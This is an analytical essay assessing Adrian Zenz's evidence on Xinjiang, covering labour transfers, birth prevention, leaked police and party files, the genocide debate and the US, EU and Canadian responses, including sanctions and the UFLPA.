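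Löning's staff publicly distanced themselves from the audit. Zenz then found Chinese company reports showing that the contractor building the joint venture's test track in Turpan had employed transferred Uyghur workers. The auditors had looked only at the plant. The reports did not show that anyone inside the plant was a forced labourer, and Zenz acknowledged that direct evidence of the company hiring former detainees was impossible to obtain. Volkswagen announced the sale of the plant in November 2024, citing economic reasons.

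Zenz found that staff from Markor, the Xinjiang partner of the German chemical company BASF, had joined official teams that stayed in villages and entered homes at night. His evidence implicated Markor in state surveillance but did not show forced labour in its joint ventures with BASF. After German media published the findings, BASF announced that it would sell its stakes in the ventures.

### Evidence that transfers continue

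Zenz thinks the policy of placing camp detainees in factories probably ended in late 2019, although many of them may still be in those jobs. He found no policy documents on these placements dated after early 2019. In 2024 he therefore replaced his three flows with two systems, camp placements and a much larger transfer programme that included the village factories.

Officials reported 3.17 million transfers in 2021, 3.03 million in 2022 and 3.05 million in the first nine months of 2023, almost 11 per cent above their target. Because some people move more than once a year, Zenz estimates that the number of individuals is about a tenth lower. The totals also include people who found work on their own or through private agencies. Zenz says so in one part of the statement, but in his summary he calls the 2023 total "forced labor transfers", which overstates what the figures show.

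Zenz gave other evidence that the pressure had increased. Xinjiang's employment plan for 2021–25 required work for "every single person who is able to work", where earlier policy had aimed for one job per household. In 2021 the government sent 400,000 officials to check rural incomes, and they selected 774,000 households for continuous monitoring. (Zenz writes that they checked 12 million households, but this must mean people, since Xinjiang has only about 26 million residents.) If a household's income fell, the first remedy listed was a labour transfer.

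Land policy could also force people to look for paid work. By 2023, farmers in one township in Zhaosu county had given larger operators the rights to 90 per cent of the farmland, and in one village more than 500 people then entered the transfer programme. The township's party secretary said the farmers gave up their land voluntarily. Zenz regards such land deals as one of the main means of coercion, but the article he cites does not record what the farmers wanted.

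Xinjiang also planned to send more workers to other provinces. Zenz calculated that the number from one group, people the state had officially lifted out of poverty, would rise by 38 per cent, from about 27,600 in 2022 to 38,000 in 2023. This increase is based on a planning target, so it doesn't show how many went. The latest evidence in his statement dates from early 2024.

### Are the transfers voluntary?

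The Chinese government maintains that people choose these jobs freely, sign contracts and earn more than they did from farming. Some evidence supports this. China has moved rural workers into industry for decades, and Xinjiang's transfers began long before the camps. A 2005 report by the national statistics bureau found that about half of transferred workers in Xinjiang found jobs themselves, 20 per cent through family or friends and 30 per cent through the state. Zenz accepts that some people probably welcomed the work and that transfers can raise incomes. Critics can object that a policy document, however harsh, does not show whether a particular worker consented.

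However, the same report said the state organised too few of the transfers, and later documents are harder to reconcile with free choice. Xinjiang's 2017 poverty plan described people's "inner motivation" to work as insufficient and told officials to stimulate it, which could mean anything from encouragement to threats. A more specific 2018 directive from Yanqi county required 95 per cent of transferred workers to stay in their jobs. Anyone who wanted to leave temporarily needed approval from several government offices, and officials had to track where they went. These rules restricted workers' freedom to leave, whether or not they had taken the jobs willingly.

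Anar Sabit, a Kazakh woman who survived the camps, saw street cleaners from southern Xinjiang in the northern city of Kuytun in 2017. A relative who worked for the government told her that the cleaners were transferred workers and that officials locked them in dormitories at night. *The New York Times* later obtained undercover footage of transferred workers in Kuytun, who said they could not freely leave their guarded compound. The two accounts support each other and fit the Yanqi rules, although they concern only one city.

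Lehr's team interviewed former detainees, who said officials had threatened to detain them again if they refused to work. Some earned less in a year than the legal minimum wage for a month. Lehr told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that some of the rural poor had reportedly received similar threats. Her evidence is strongest for former detainees, because her team interviewed them directly.

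Some Chinese research on labour transfers predates the camps. In a 2007 report that Zenz cites, a township leader near Kashgar said that farmers close to towns went willingly but that officials used compulsion in remote villages. In 2016 other Chinese researchers found that Uyghurs often resisted transfers even when employers offered decent pay and free housing. These findings suggest that many people did not want to go, but that some could still refuse. By 2017 the authorities were detaining people on a huge scale, and refusing an official's request had become much more dangerous.

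The evidence of coercion is very strong for camp placements. For other transfers, there is good evidence that the state put heavy pressure on people and confined some of them. The documents do not show that all of the nearly three million people transferred each year were forced labourers, and they do not show which ones were.

### From one factory to a whole region

American law already banned imports made with forced labour, but customs officers could act only after linking particular goods to it. In December 2018 the Associated Press traced American sportswear to Hetian Taida, a clothing company with a factory inside a camp compound in Hotan. US customs issued a withhold release order against the company in October 2019, before Zenz testified. Jim McGovern, the chair of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, dated the order to 1 October and Turkel to 7 October. Zenz told the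 commission that, days before the order took effect, Hetian Taida had shipped 1.2 million baby pyjamas and sleeper blankets bound for the retailer Costco.

When McGovern asked the witnesses whether the United States should ban all imports from Xinjiang, Turkel said yes. Zenz wanted, at a minimum, to make companies prove that their goods were made without forced labour, and thought a general ban on goods from low-skilled, labour-intensive manufacturing was feasible. Michael Posner, a former State Department official who taught at New York University, also wanted to put the burden of proof on companies. Lehr was more cautious about the economic effects of a ban and suggested a public watchlist of companies. Zenz advised Congress to pass a separate law on forced labour instead of addressing it in the human rights bill then before the House.

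McGovern and the commission's co-chair, Marco Rubio, introduced the first version of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) in March 2020, five months after the hearing. Customs also widened its orders, stopping cotton from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps in early December 2020 and all cotton and tomato products from Xinjiang in January 2021.

Zenz says that his research on coercive cotton picking led to the January 2021 order. He had published it the month before, so it may well have contributed. But he supports this claim only with his own study and a news report, both from 2020, and neither could show what customs officials relied on when they issued the order. Customs had also acted against the Corps's cotton about two weeks before his study appeared, and a study of cotton picking can hardly explain the ban on tomatoes.

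The UFLPA became law in December 2021 and took effect the following June. Its presumption of forced labour covers goods made even partly in Xinjiang and goods that companies on a government list make anywhere in China. An importer can try to show that the law does not apply because the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. Otherwise the importer must answer all of customs' questions, follow official guidance on checking supply chains and provide "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was involved. If audits in Xinjiang are as unreliable as Zenz says, very few importers could meet these requirements.

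The UFLPA closely resembles what Zenz asked for in 2019, and he says the evidence presented at the October hearing led to it. Although the law does not name him, it requires officials to assess "pairing assistance" and "poverty alleviation" schemes, both of which he had described at the hearing. But Turkel and Posner had made much the same request about the burden of proof, and Lehr had presented her own research on the schemes. The hearing probably influenced the law, but Zenz's own influence is harder to establish.

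Customs publishes figures on shipments it has detained under the UFLPA. In April 2024 Zenz reported that most had arrived from other Asian countries, such as Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand. Electronics were the largest category by value, followed by clothing and textiles. He also pointed out that Xinjiang's foreign trade had grown by 57 per cent in 2022 despite the American measures. He mistakenly called this a tenfold increase in trade, when the growth rate had risen about tenfold. The region is a trade route to Central Asia, so some of the growth may have come from goods made elsewhere in China.

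Lehr had warned in 2019 that goods shut out of the United States might go to Europe instead. The European Parliament's draft of a European Union ban on products of forced labour would have put the burden of proof on companies, but negotiators removed this provision in March 2024. Investigators must therefore prove forced labour themselves, though they can use other evidence if a company or public authority withholds information. Zenz suggested that they combine this rule with the new ILO handbook, and treat a coercive state policy plus a supply link to Xinjiang as sufficient proof. The EU adopted the regulation in November 2024, and the ban is due to apply from December 2027.

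## Births and official responsibility: evidence from statistics and leaked files

In the autumn of 2018 Zenz did not think China was committing genocide. When a Canadian MP asked whether events in Xinjiang were moving towards it, he told the House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights that the goal was "not to literally destroy, kill or eliminate an ethnic minority". He said China's leaders liked to present the country as a multi-ethnic empire, so they needed minorities to exist, as long as they spoke Chinese and put the party before their religion. He had said much the same to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee three weeks earlier.

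Zenz changed his mind about whether the repression in Xinjiang was genocide because of birth statistics. In late June 2020 he published a study of sterilisation and contraception in the region, and in July he told the Canadian House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights that the evidence met a criterion in the 1948 Genocide Convention. Under the treaty, any one of five acts, including killing and "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group", amounts to genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

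Zenz had not found evidence of mass killing, so he relied on a different clause of the Genocide Convention. His language grew firmer over time. In 2020 he spoke of "demographic genocide" but asked Canada for a full legal determination. In June 2021 he told the Senate that his research documented Beijing's "intent to commit slow genocide". His 2023 written statement to the House Select Committee, *The Chinese Communist Party (CCP)'s Policies in Xinjiang*, repeated the charge and added leaked evidence about China's leaders.

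### The birth figures

Most of the numbers come from Chinese yearbooks and local government reports. In the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, where minorities made up over 90 per cent of the population, natural population growth (births minus deaths) fell by 73 per cent between 2015 and 2018. For 2019, Zenz compared 35 counties where most people belonged to minorities with 28 where most were Han. Birth rates fell by 50 per cent in the minority counties and 20 per cent in the Han counties, compared with about 4 per cent nationally.

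Sterilisation was once much rarer in Xinjiang than in the rest of China. After the one-child policy ended in 2016, the rate fell sharply nationally but rose sharply in Xinjiang. In 2018 the region carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 33 elsewhere.

For 2019, Hotan city planned to sterilise 34 per cent of married women of childbearing age and Guma county 14 per cent, whereas the region as a whole had sterilised 1.1 per cent in 2018. In Canada, Zenz described the two targets as shares of all rural women of reproductive age, a different group. Xinjiang's health commission budgeted 260 million yuan (about $36 million) for free birth-prevention surgery in 2019 and 2020. In August 2020 Kizilsu prefecture reported that 88 per cent of women of childbearing age had adopted "long-term effective" contraception, which means sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD). It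 also reported no births outside the government's plan in 2019.

Zenz had evidence of forced birth control besides widespread contraception, which is not proof of force. He found three government documents that made internment a punishment for breaking birth rules. In the Karakax List, a leaked spreadsheet on 311 detainees from one county, such violations were the main reason for detention. Qelbinur Sidik, a teacher the authorities had sent to work in two camps, testified at the 2023 hearing that a hospital in Urumqi had sterilised her in May 2019. She is Uzbek, so the policy also affected non-Uyghurs.

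For minority families, the major change was in the enforcement of birth limits. The legal limits had not become stricter. New rules in 2017 allowed Han couples to have as many children as minority couples, two in cities and three in the countryside.

### Disputes over the statistics

Critics have most often attacked Zenz's figure on IUDs. He told the Canadian subcommittee that 80 per cent of "all newly placed IUDs in China" in 2018 were fitted in Xinjiang, which has 1.8 per cent of the country's population. This was a net figure, insertions minus removals, although he described the subtraction the wrong way round at the hearing. Many women elsewhere were having IUDs removed after the one-child policy ended, which made the national net total small and Xinjiang's share of it large. Xinjiang accounted for only about 8.7 per cent of all IUDs inserted in China that year.

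The Grayzone, an American website hostile to US foreign policy, accused Zenz of misrepresenting the data. The current version of his study specifies net additions. The critics were right that "newly placed" would mislead most listeners, but even 8.7 per cent is nearly five times Xinjiang's share of the population.

A fall in births also looks larger when it is expressed as a percentage fall in natural growth. If a county's birth rate drops from 15 to 10 per 1,000 while its death rate stays at 6, births fall by a third but natural growth falls by more than half. Zenz explained this effect to the Senate, but not in his earlier opening statement in Canada, which he began with an 84 per cent fall in growth in Kashgar and Hotan.

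At least once, Zenz presented a target as already met. In 2020 he said Xinjiang planned for over 80 per cent of women of childbearing age in the four southern prefectures to have an IUD or be sterilised. In his 2023 statement, he said at least 80 per cent in parts of the south "were subject to forced placement" of IUDs or sterilisation. Some of these women may have chosen an IUD, or had one fitted years earlier.

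The Chinese government attributes the fall in births to later marriage, better education and equal enforcement of family planning law. Li Xiaoxia, a sociologist at the Xinjiang Academy of Social Sciences, has made the same case in articles attacking Zenz. However, changes in education or marriage rarely halve a birth rate within a year. Defenders of the policy also cite the census, which shows the Uyghur population rising from 10.0 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020, but most of that decade came before the campaign.

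It is harder to say how much of the fall in births was due to surgery, because the state was also detaining many husbands, which would have reduced births anyway. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how long the decline lasted, because Xinjiang stopped publishing population figures by area and ethnic group in its 2020 yearbook.

Zenz told the Senate that birth prevention in southern Xinjiang would probably lead to the loss of between 2.6 and 4.5 million "lives" by 2040, meaning people who would never be born. In 2023 he explained one version of this estimate. Without severe birth prevention, the south's minority population would grow from 9.5 million to 13.1 million. If it instead shrank by 2.5 per 1,000 a year, the rate he thought best suited the state's aims, it would fall to about 9 million. The two outcomes differ by 4.1 million people.

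The higher projection implies growth of about 16 per 1,000 every year for two decades. At half that rate, the population would reach only 11.1 million, and the loss would be about 2.1 million. Birth rates usually fall as a region becomes richer and more urban, so the lower figure is at least plausible. The state's supposed target is also Zenz's own calculation of what would serve its aims, not a figure he found in an official plan.

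### Genocide or crimes against humanity?

To show intent, Zenz cited Chinese writing on "optimising" the population of southern Xinjiang. In 2015 a dean at Tarim University said that the state must "end the dominance of the Uyghur ethnic group" there, by which he meant its numerical majority. Two researchers at the Xinjiang Police Academy proposed diluting groups they considered prone to extremism by settling other people among them. Zenz argued that because the south lacks the water and farmland for enough Han settlers, the state could change the balance substantially only by preventing Uyghur births.

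A 2019 document from Xinjiang's health commission is more important than academics' blunt statements, because academics do not set policy. In it, the commission planned to cut birth rates in the south by at least 4 per 1,000 and to have at least 90 per cent of women in rural areas on long-term contraception. It described the aim as a birth control policy "equal for all ethnic groups", the same phrase Xi Jinping had used in a secret speech in 2014. This is good evidence that officials intended to reduce minority births and believed they were following Xi.

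The statistics and leaked files are weaker evidence of an intent to destroy the Uyghurs. Zenz and Erin Rosenberg, a specialist in international law, cite rulings by the International Court of Justice that a perpetrator must intend to destroy at least a substantial part of a group. They argue that preventing millions of births meets this test. But on Zenz's own projection, about 9 million people from minorities would still live in southern Xinjiang in 2040. A government that wants a group to be smaller and easier to control may not want to destroy it. The German law professors who testified alongside Zenz in 2021 doubted that anyone could prove an intent to destroy the group.

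Zenz and Rosenberg reply that the loss should be measured against the population that would otherwise have existed. They add that the state has also imprisoned Uyghur intellectuals and religious leaders and separated children from their parents, which threatens the group's survival in other ways. They say that even governments that reject the finding of genocide must accept that there is a serious risk of it. This is their more persuasive argument, since the duty to prevent genocide applies even if genocide has not yet happened.

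The difficulty over intent came up at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recorded in *The Chinese Communist Party's Uyghur Genocide* (2023). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested to Zenz that the party no longer wanted Uyghurs or their children to exist. Zenz answered more narrowly that the party aimed to reduce birth rates and dilute a population it saw as a security threat. Asked whether ending Uyghur births fitted the definition of genocide, he said yes, because the Genocide Convention covers the prevention of births. He did not mention the convention's separate requirement of an intent to destroy.

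In December 2021, the unofficial Uyghur Tribunal found that China had committed genocide by preventing births, though it had no evidence of mass killing. Zenz was one of its main witnesses on birth prevention, so its judgment does not independently confirm his research.

The case for crimes against humanity is much stronger. The charge requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians but not a plan to destroy a group, and it can cover unlawful imprisonment, torture, persecution and forced sterilisation. Rosenberg also argued that coerced labour transfers could amount to the crime of forcible transfer. That argument is less certain, because only about 13 per cent of transfers in the first ten months of 2018 took people outside their home prefecture, and prosecutors would have to show that the purpose was to remove them from their communities.

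The UN human rights office reached a similar view in a report of 31 August 2022. It concluded that arbitrary detention in Xinjiang "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", and found credible indications that officials had violated reproductive rights through coercive birth control. It made no finding of genocide. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

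### What the leaked files add

Public documents had shown what local officials built, bought and planned, but much less about who in Beijing knew or gave the orders. Three leaks provided some of this missing information.

The China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, consist of a classified directive and four shorter bulletins. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, signed the directive, which gave officials across the region instructions for managing the camps and preventing escapes. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur living in exile, passed on the papers from a source in Xinjiang. Zenz and James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, were among the specialists who judged them authentic. The directive is strong evidence against regional leaders but provides little evidence about Beijing's role.

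The Xinjiang Papers contain evidence about more senior officials. *The New York Times* reported on them in November 2019, and two years later the Uyghur Tribunal released transcripts of 11 documents, including secret speeches that Xi gave in 2014. Zenz examined the files for the tribunal, and the China scholars David Tobin and James Millward reviewed his work. The tribunal withheld the originals to protect the source, so other researchers cannot inspect the paper or stamps.

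Zenz told Congress that the speeches linked Xi to most of the later policies, from internment to boarding schools. In one, Xi said that "those who should be seized should be seized". In another, he called "population proportion and population security" foundations of long-term stability, and a senior Xinjiang official repeated the phrase in 2020. Chinese officials constantly quote their leader, so the repetition shows where they sought authority for a policy but does not prove that Xi designed it. More concretely, the central authorities issued a directive in December 2017 ordering the settlement of 300,000 people, mostly Han, in southern Xinjiang by 2022.

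Some evidence that central institutions were involved comes from public sources and does not depend on the leaked files. In April 2017 the newspaper *Legal Daily* reported that Xinjiang had consulted three central bodies while drafting the regulation that the government later cited as the legal basis for the camps. In 2018 a commission of the national legislature approved a revision that explicitly covered the "training centres".

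The Xinjiang Police Files are the largest of the three leaks, with tens of thousands of documents and nearly 3,000 images of detained Uyghurs. A hacker took them from police networks in Konasheher and Tekes counties. The files include instructions for camp guards to use sniper rifles and machine guns, and to shackle and hood detainees when moving them. Some photographs retain the date, camera model and serial number. Zenz described his checks on the files in an academic journal, and the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and other news organisations verified parts of the material, partly by tracing relatives of people in the pictures.

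The files also contain transcripts of speeches by Chen Quanguo, who told police to shoot dead anyone who tried to escape. The transcripts are Word documents without official formatting. The speech that Zenz's team translated in full for Congress is a scan of a paper copy marked as classified. Zhao Kezhi, China's Minister of Public Security, gave it in Urumqi on 15 June 2018 after a five-day tour that he said Xi had approved.

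Zhao praised the camps and said their work must continue for a long time. He complained four times that prisons and detention centres were overcrowded. He described prison projects worth about 4.5 billion yuan, which would add 57,300 places by the end of the year, and promised to look into more money for the camps. According to Zhao, Xi had responded to a colleague's report on prison problems in 2017 by ordering more staff, capacity and investment.

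Zhao also said that two million people in Xinjiang had been influenced by separatist or pan-Islamic ideas, and that more than two million in the south had been severely influenced by religious extremism. Zenz told Congress that this supported his estimate of one to two million detainees, but conceded that Zhao never said the authorities had detained all these people. The numbers describe a perceived threat, so they are poor evidence of how many people were in camps.

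The speech proves that a central minister knew about the camps and supported them. The evidence about Xi is slightly less direct. Zenz wrote that Xi had approved the internment drive and ordered new and expanded internment facilities, but the order Zhao quoted came in a passage about prisons, and the translators added the words "in detention facilities" in brackets. Xi clearly knew that the crackdown was filling the prisons and wanted room for more inmates. Since Zhao also presented the camps as part of Xi's strategy, it is very hard to believe that Xi did not know about them and approve of them.

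### Sanctions and findings of genocide

Governments and legislatures responded to the abuses over several years, but few of their official texts rely openly on Zenz.

| Date | Response | Does the official text cite Zenz? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2020 | US Global Magnitsky sanctions on Chen, three other officials and the Xinjiang police | No |
| 21 October 2020 | Canadian subcommittee finds genocide | Its full report, in March 2021, cites his testimony |
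| 19 January 2021 | US State Department declares genocide and crimes against humanity | No |
| 22 March 2021 | Coordinated sanctions by the US, EU, UK and Canada | No |
| May 2022 | UK House of Commons discusses the police files | The discussion concerned files he had published |
| 24 May 2023 | House Select Committee adopts proposals on Xinjiang | Yes |

The July 2020 sanctions came ten days after Zenz's study of births. The administration knew of the research, because Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had named Zenz in a statement on the day the study appeared. But the Treasury's announcement focused on detention and surveillance, and members of Congress had been asking for such sanctions since 2018.

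His influence is clearest in Canada. The subcommittee heard his evidence on births in July 2020 and made its finding of genocide three months later, though it had also heard from many other witnesses. In February 2021 the House of Commons voted 266 to 0 to recognise a genocide, with almost all of the cabinet abstaining. The State Department's decision was more contested. *Foreign Policy* reported that the department's lawyers had thought there was enough evidence for crimes against humanity but not for genocide.

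In March 2021 the EU, Britain and Canada sanctioned four current or former Xinjiang officials and the police force of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, but left out Chen. China retaliated the same day against ten Europeans, including Zenz and eight legislators. It banned them and their families from entering the country and barred organisations connected with them from doing business there. Within a week it also sanctioned British parliamentarians, the Canadian MP Michael Chong and the Canadian subcommittee itself. China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in April 2025, but that decision did not cover Zenz.

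The first of Zenz's three requests at the 2023 hearing was for sanctions on central government officials, none of whom the United States had yet punished over Xinjiang. His list ran from Xi and Zhao down to Hu Lianhe, a deputy director of the party office that coordinates Xinjiang policy. That December the Treasury imposed sanctions on Hu and on Gao Qi, a former police chief in Xinjiang whom Zenz had quoted in his statement, but it did not credit Zenz. As of late 2026, no American sanctions on Xi, Zhao or the other senior leaders on the list are known.

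He also asked the government to explain how it would meet its treaty obligation to prevent genocide. The government is not known to have published such a plan.

The United States has partly met his third request, for limits on American investment in Chinese companies involved in repression, surveillance or military modernisation. A 2021 order already barred Americans from buying shares in certain surveillance companies, including Hikvision. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. These newer rules, which are meant to protect national security, largely exempt publicly traded shares, so they do little to limit investment by the pension funds that Zenz mentioned.
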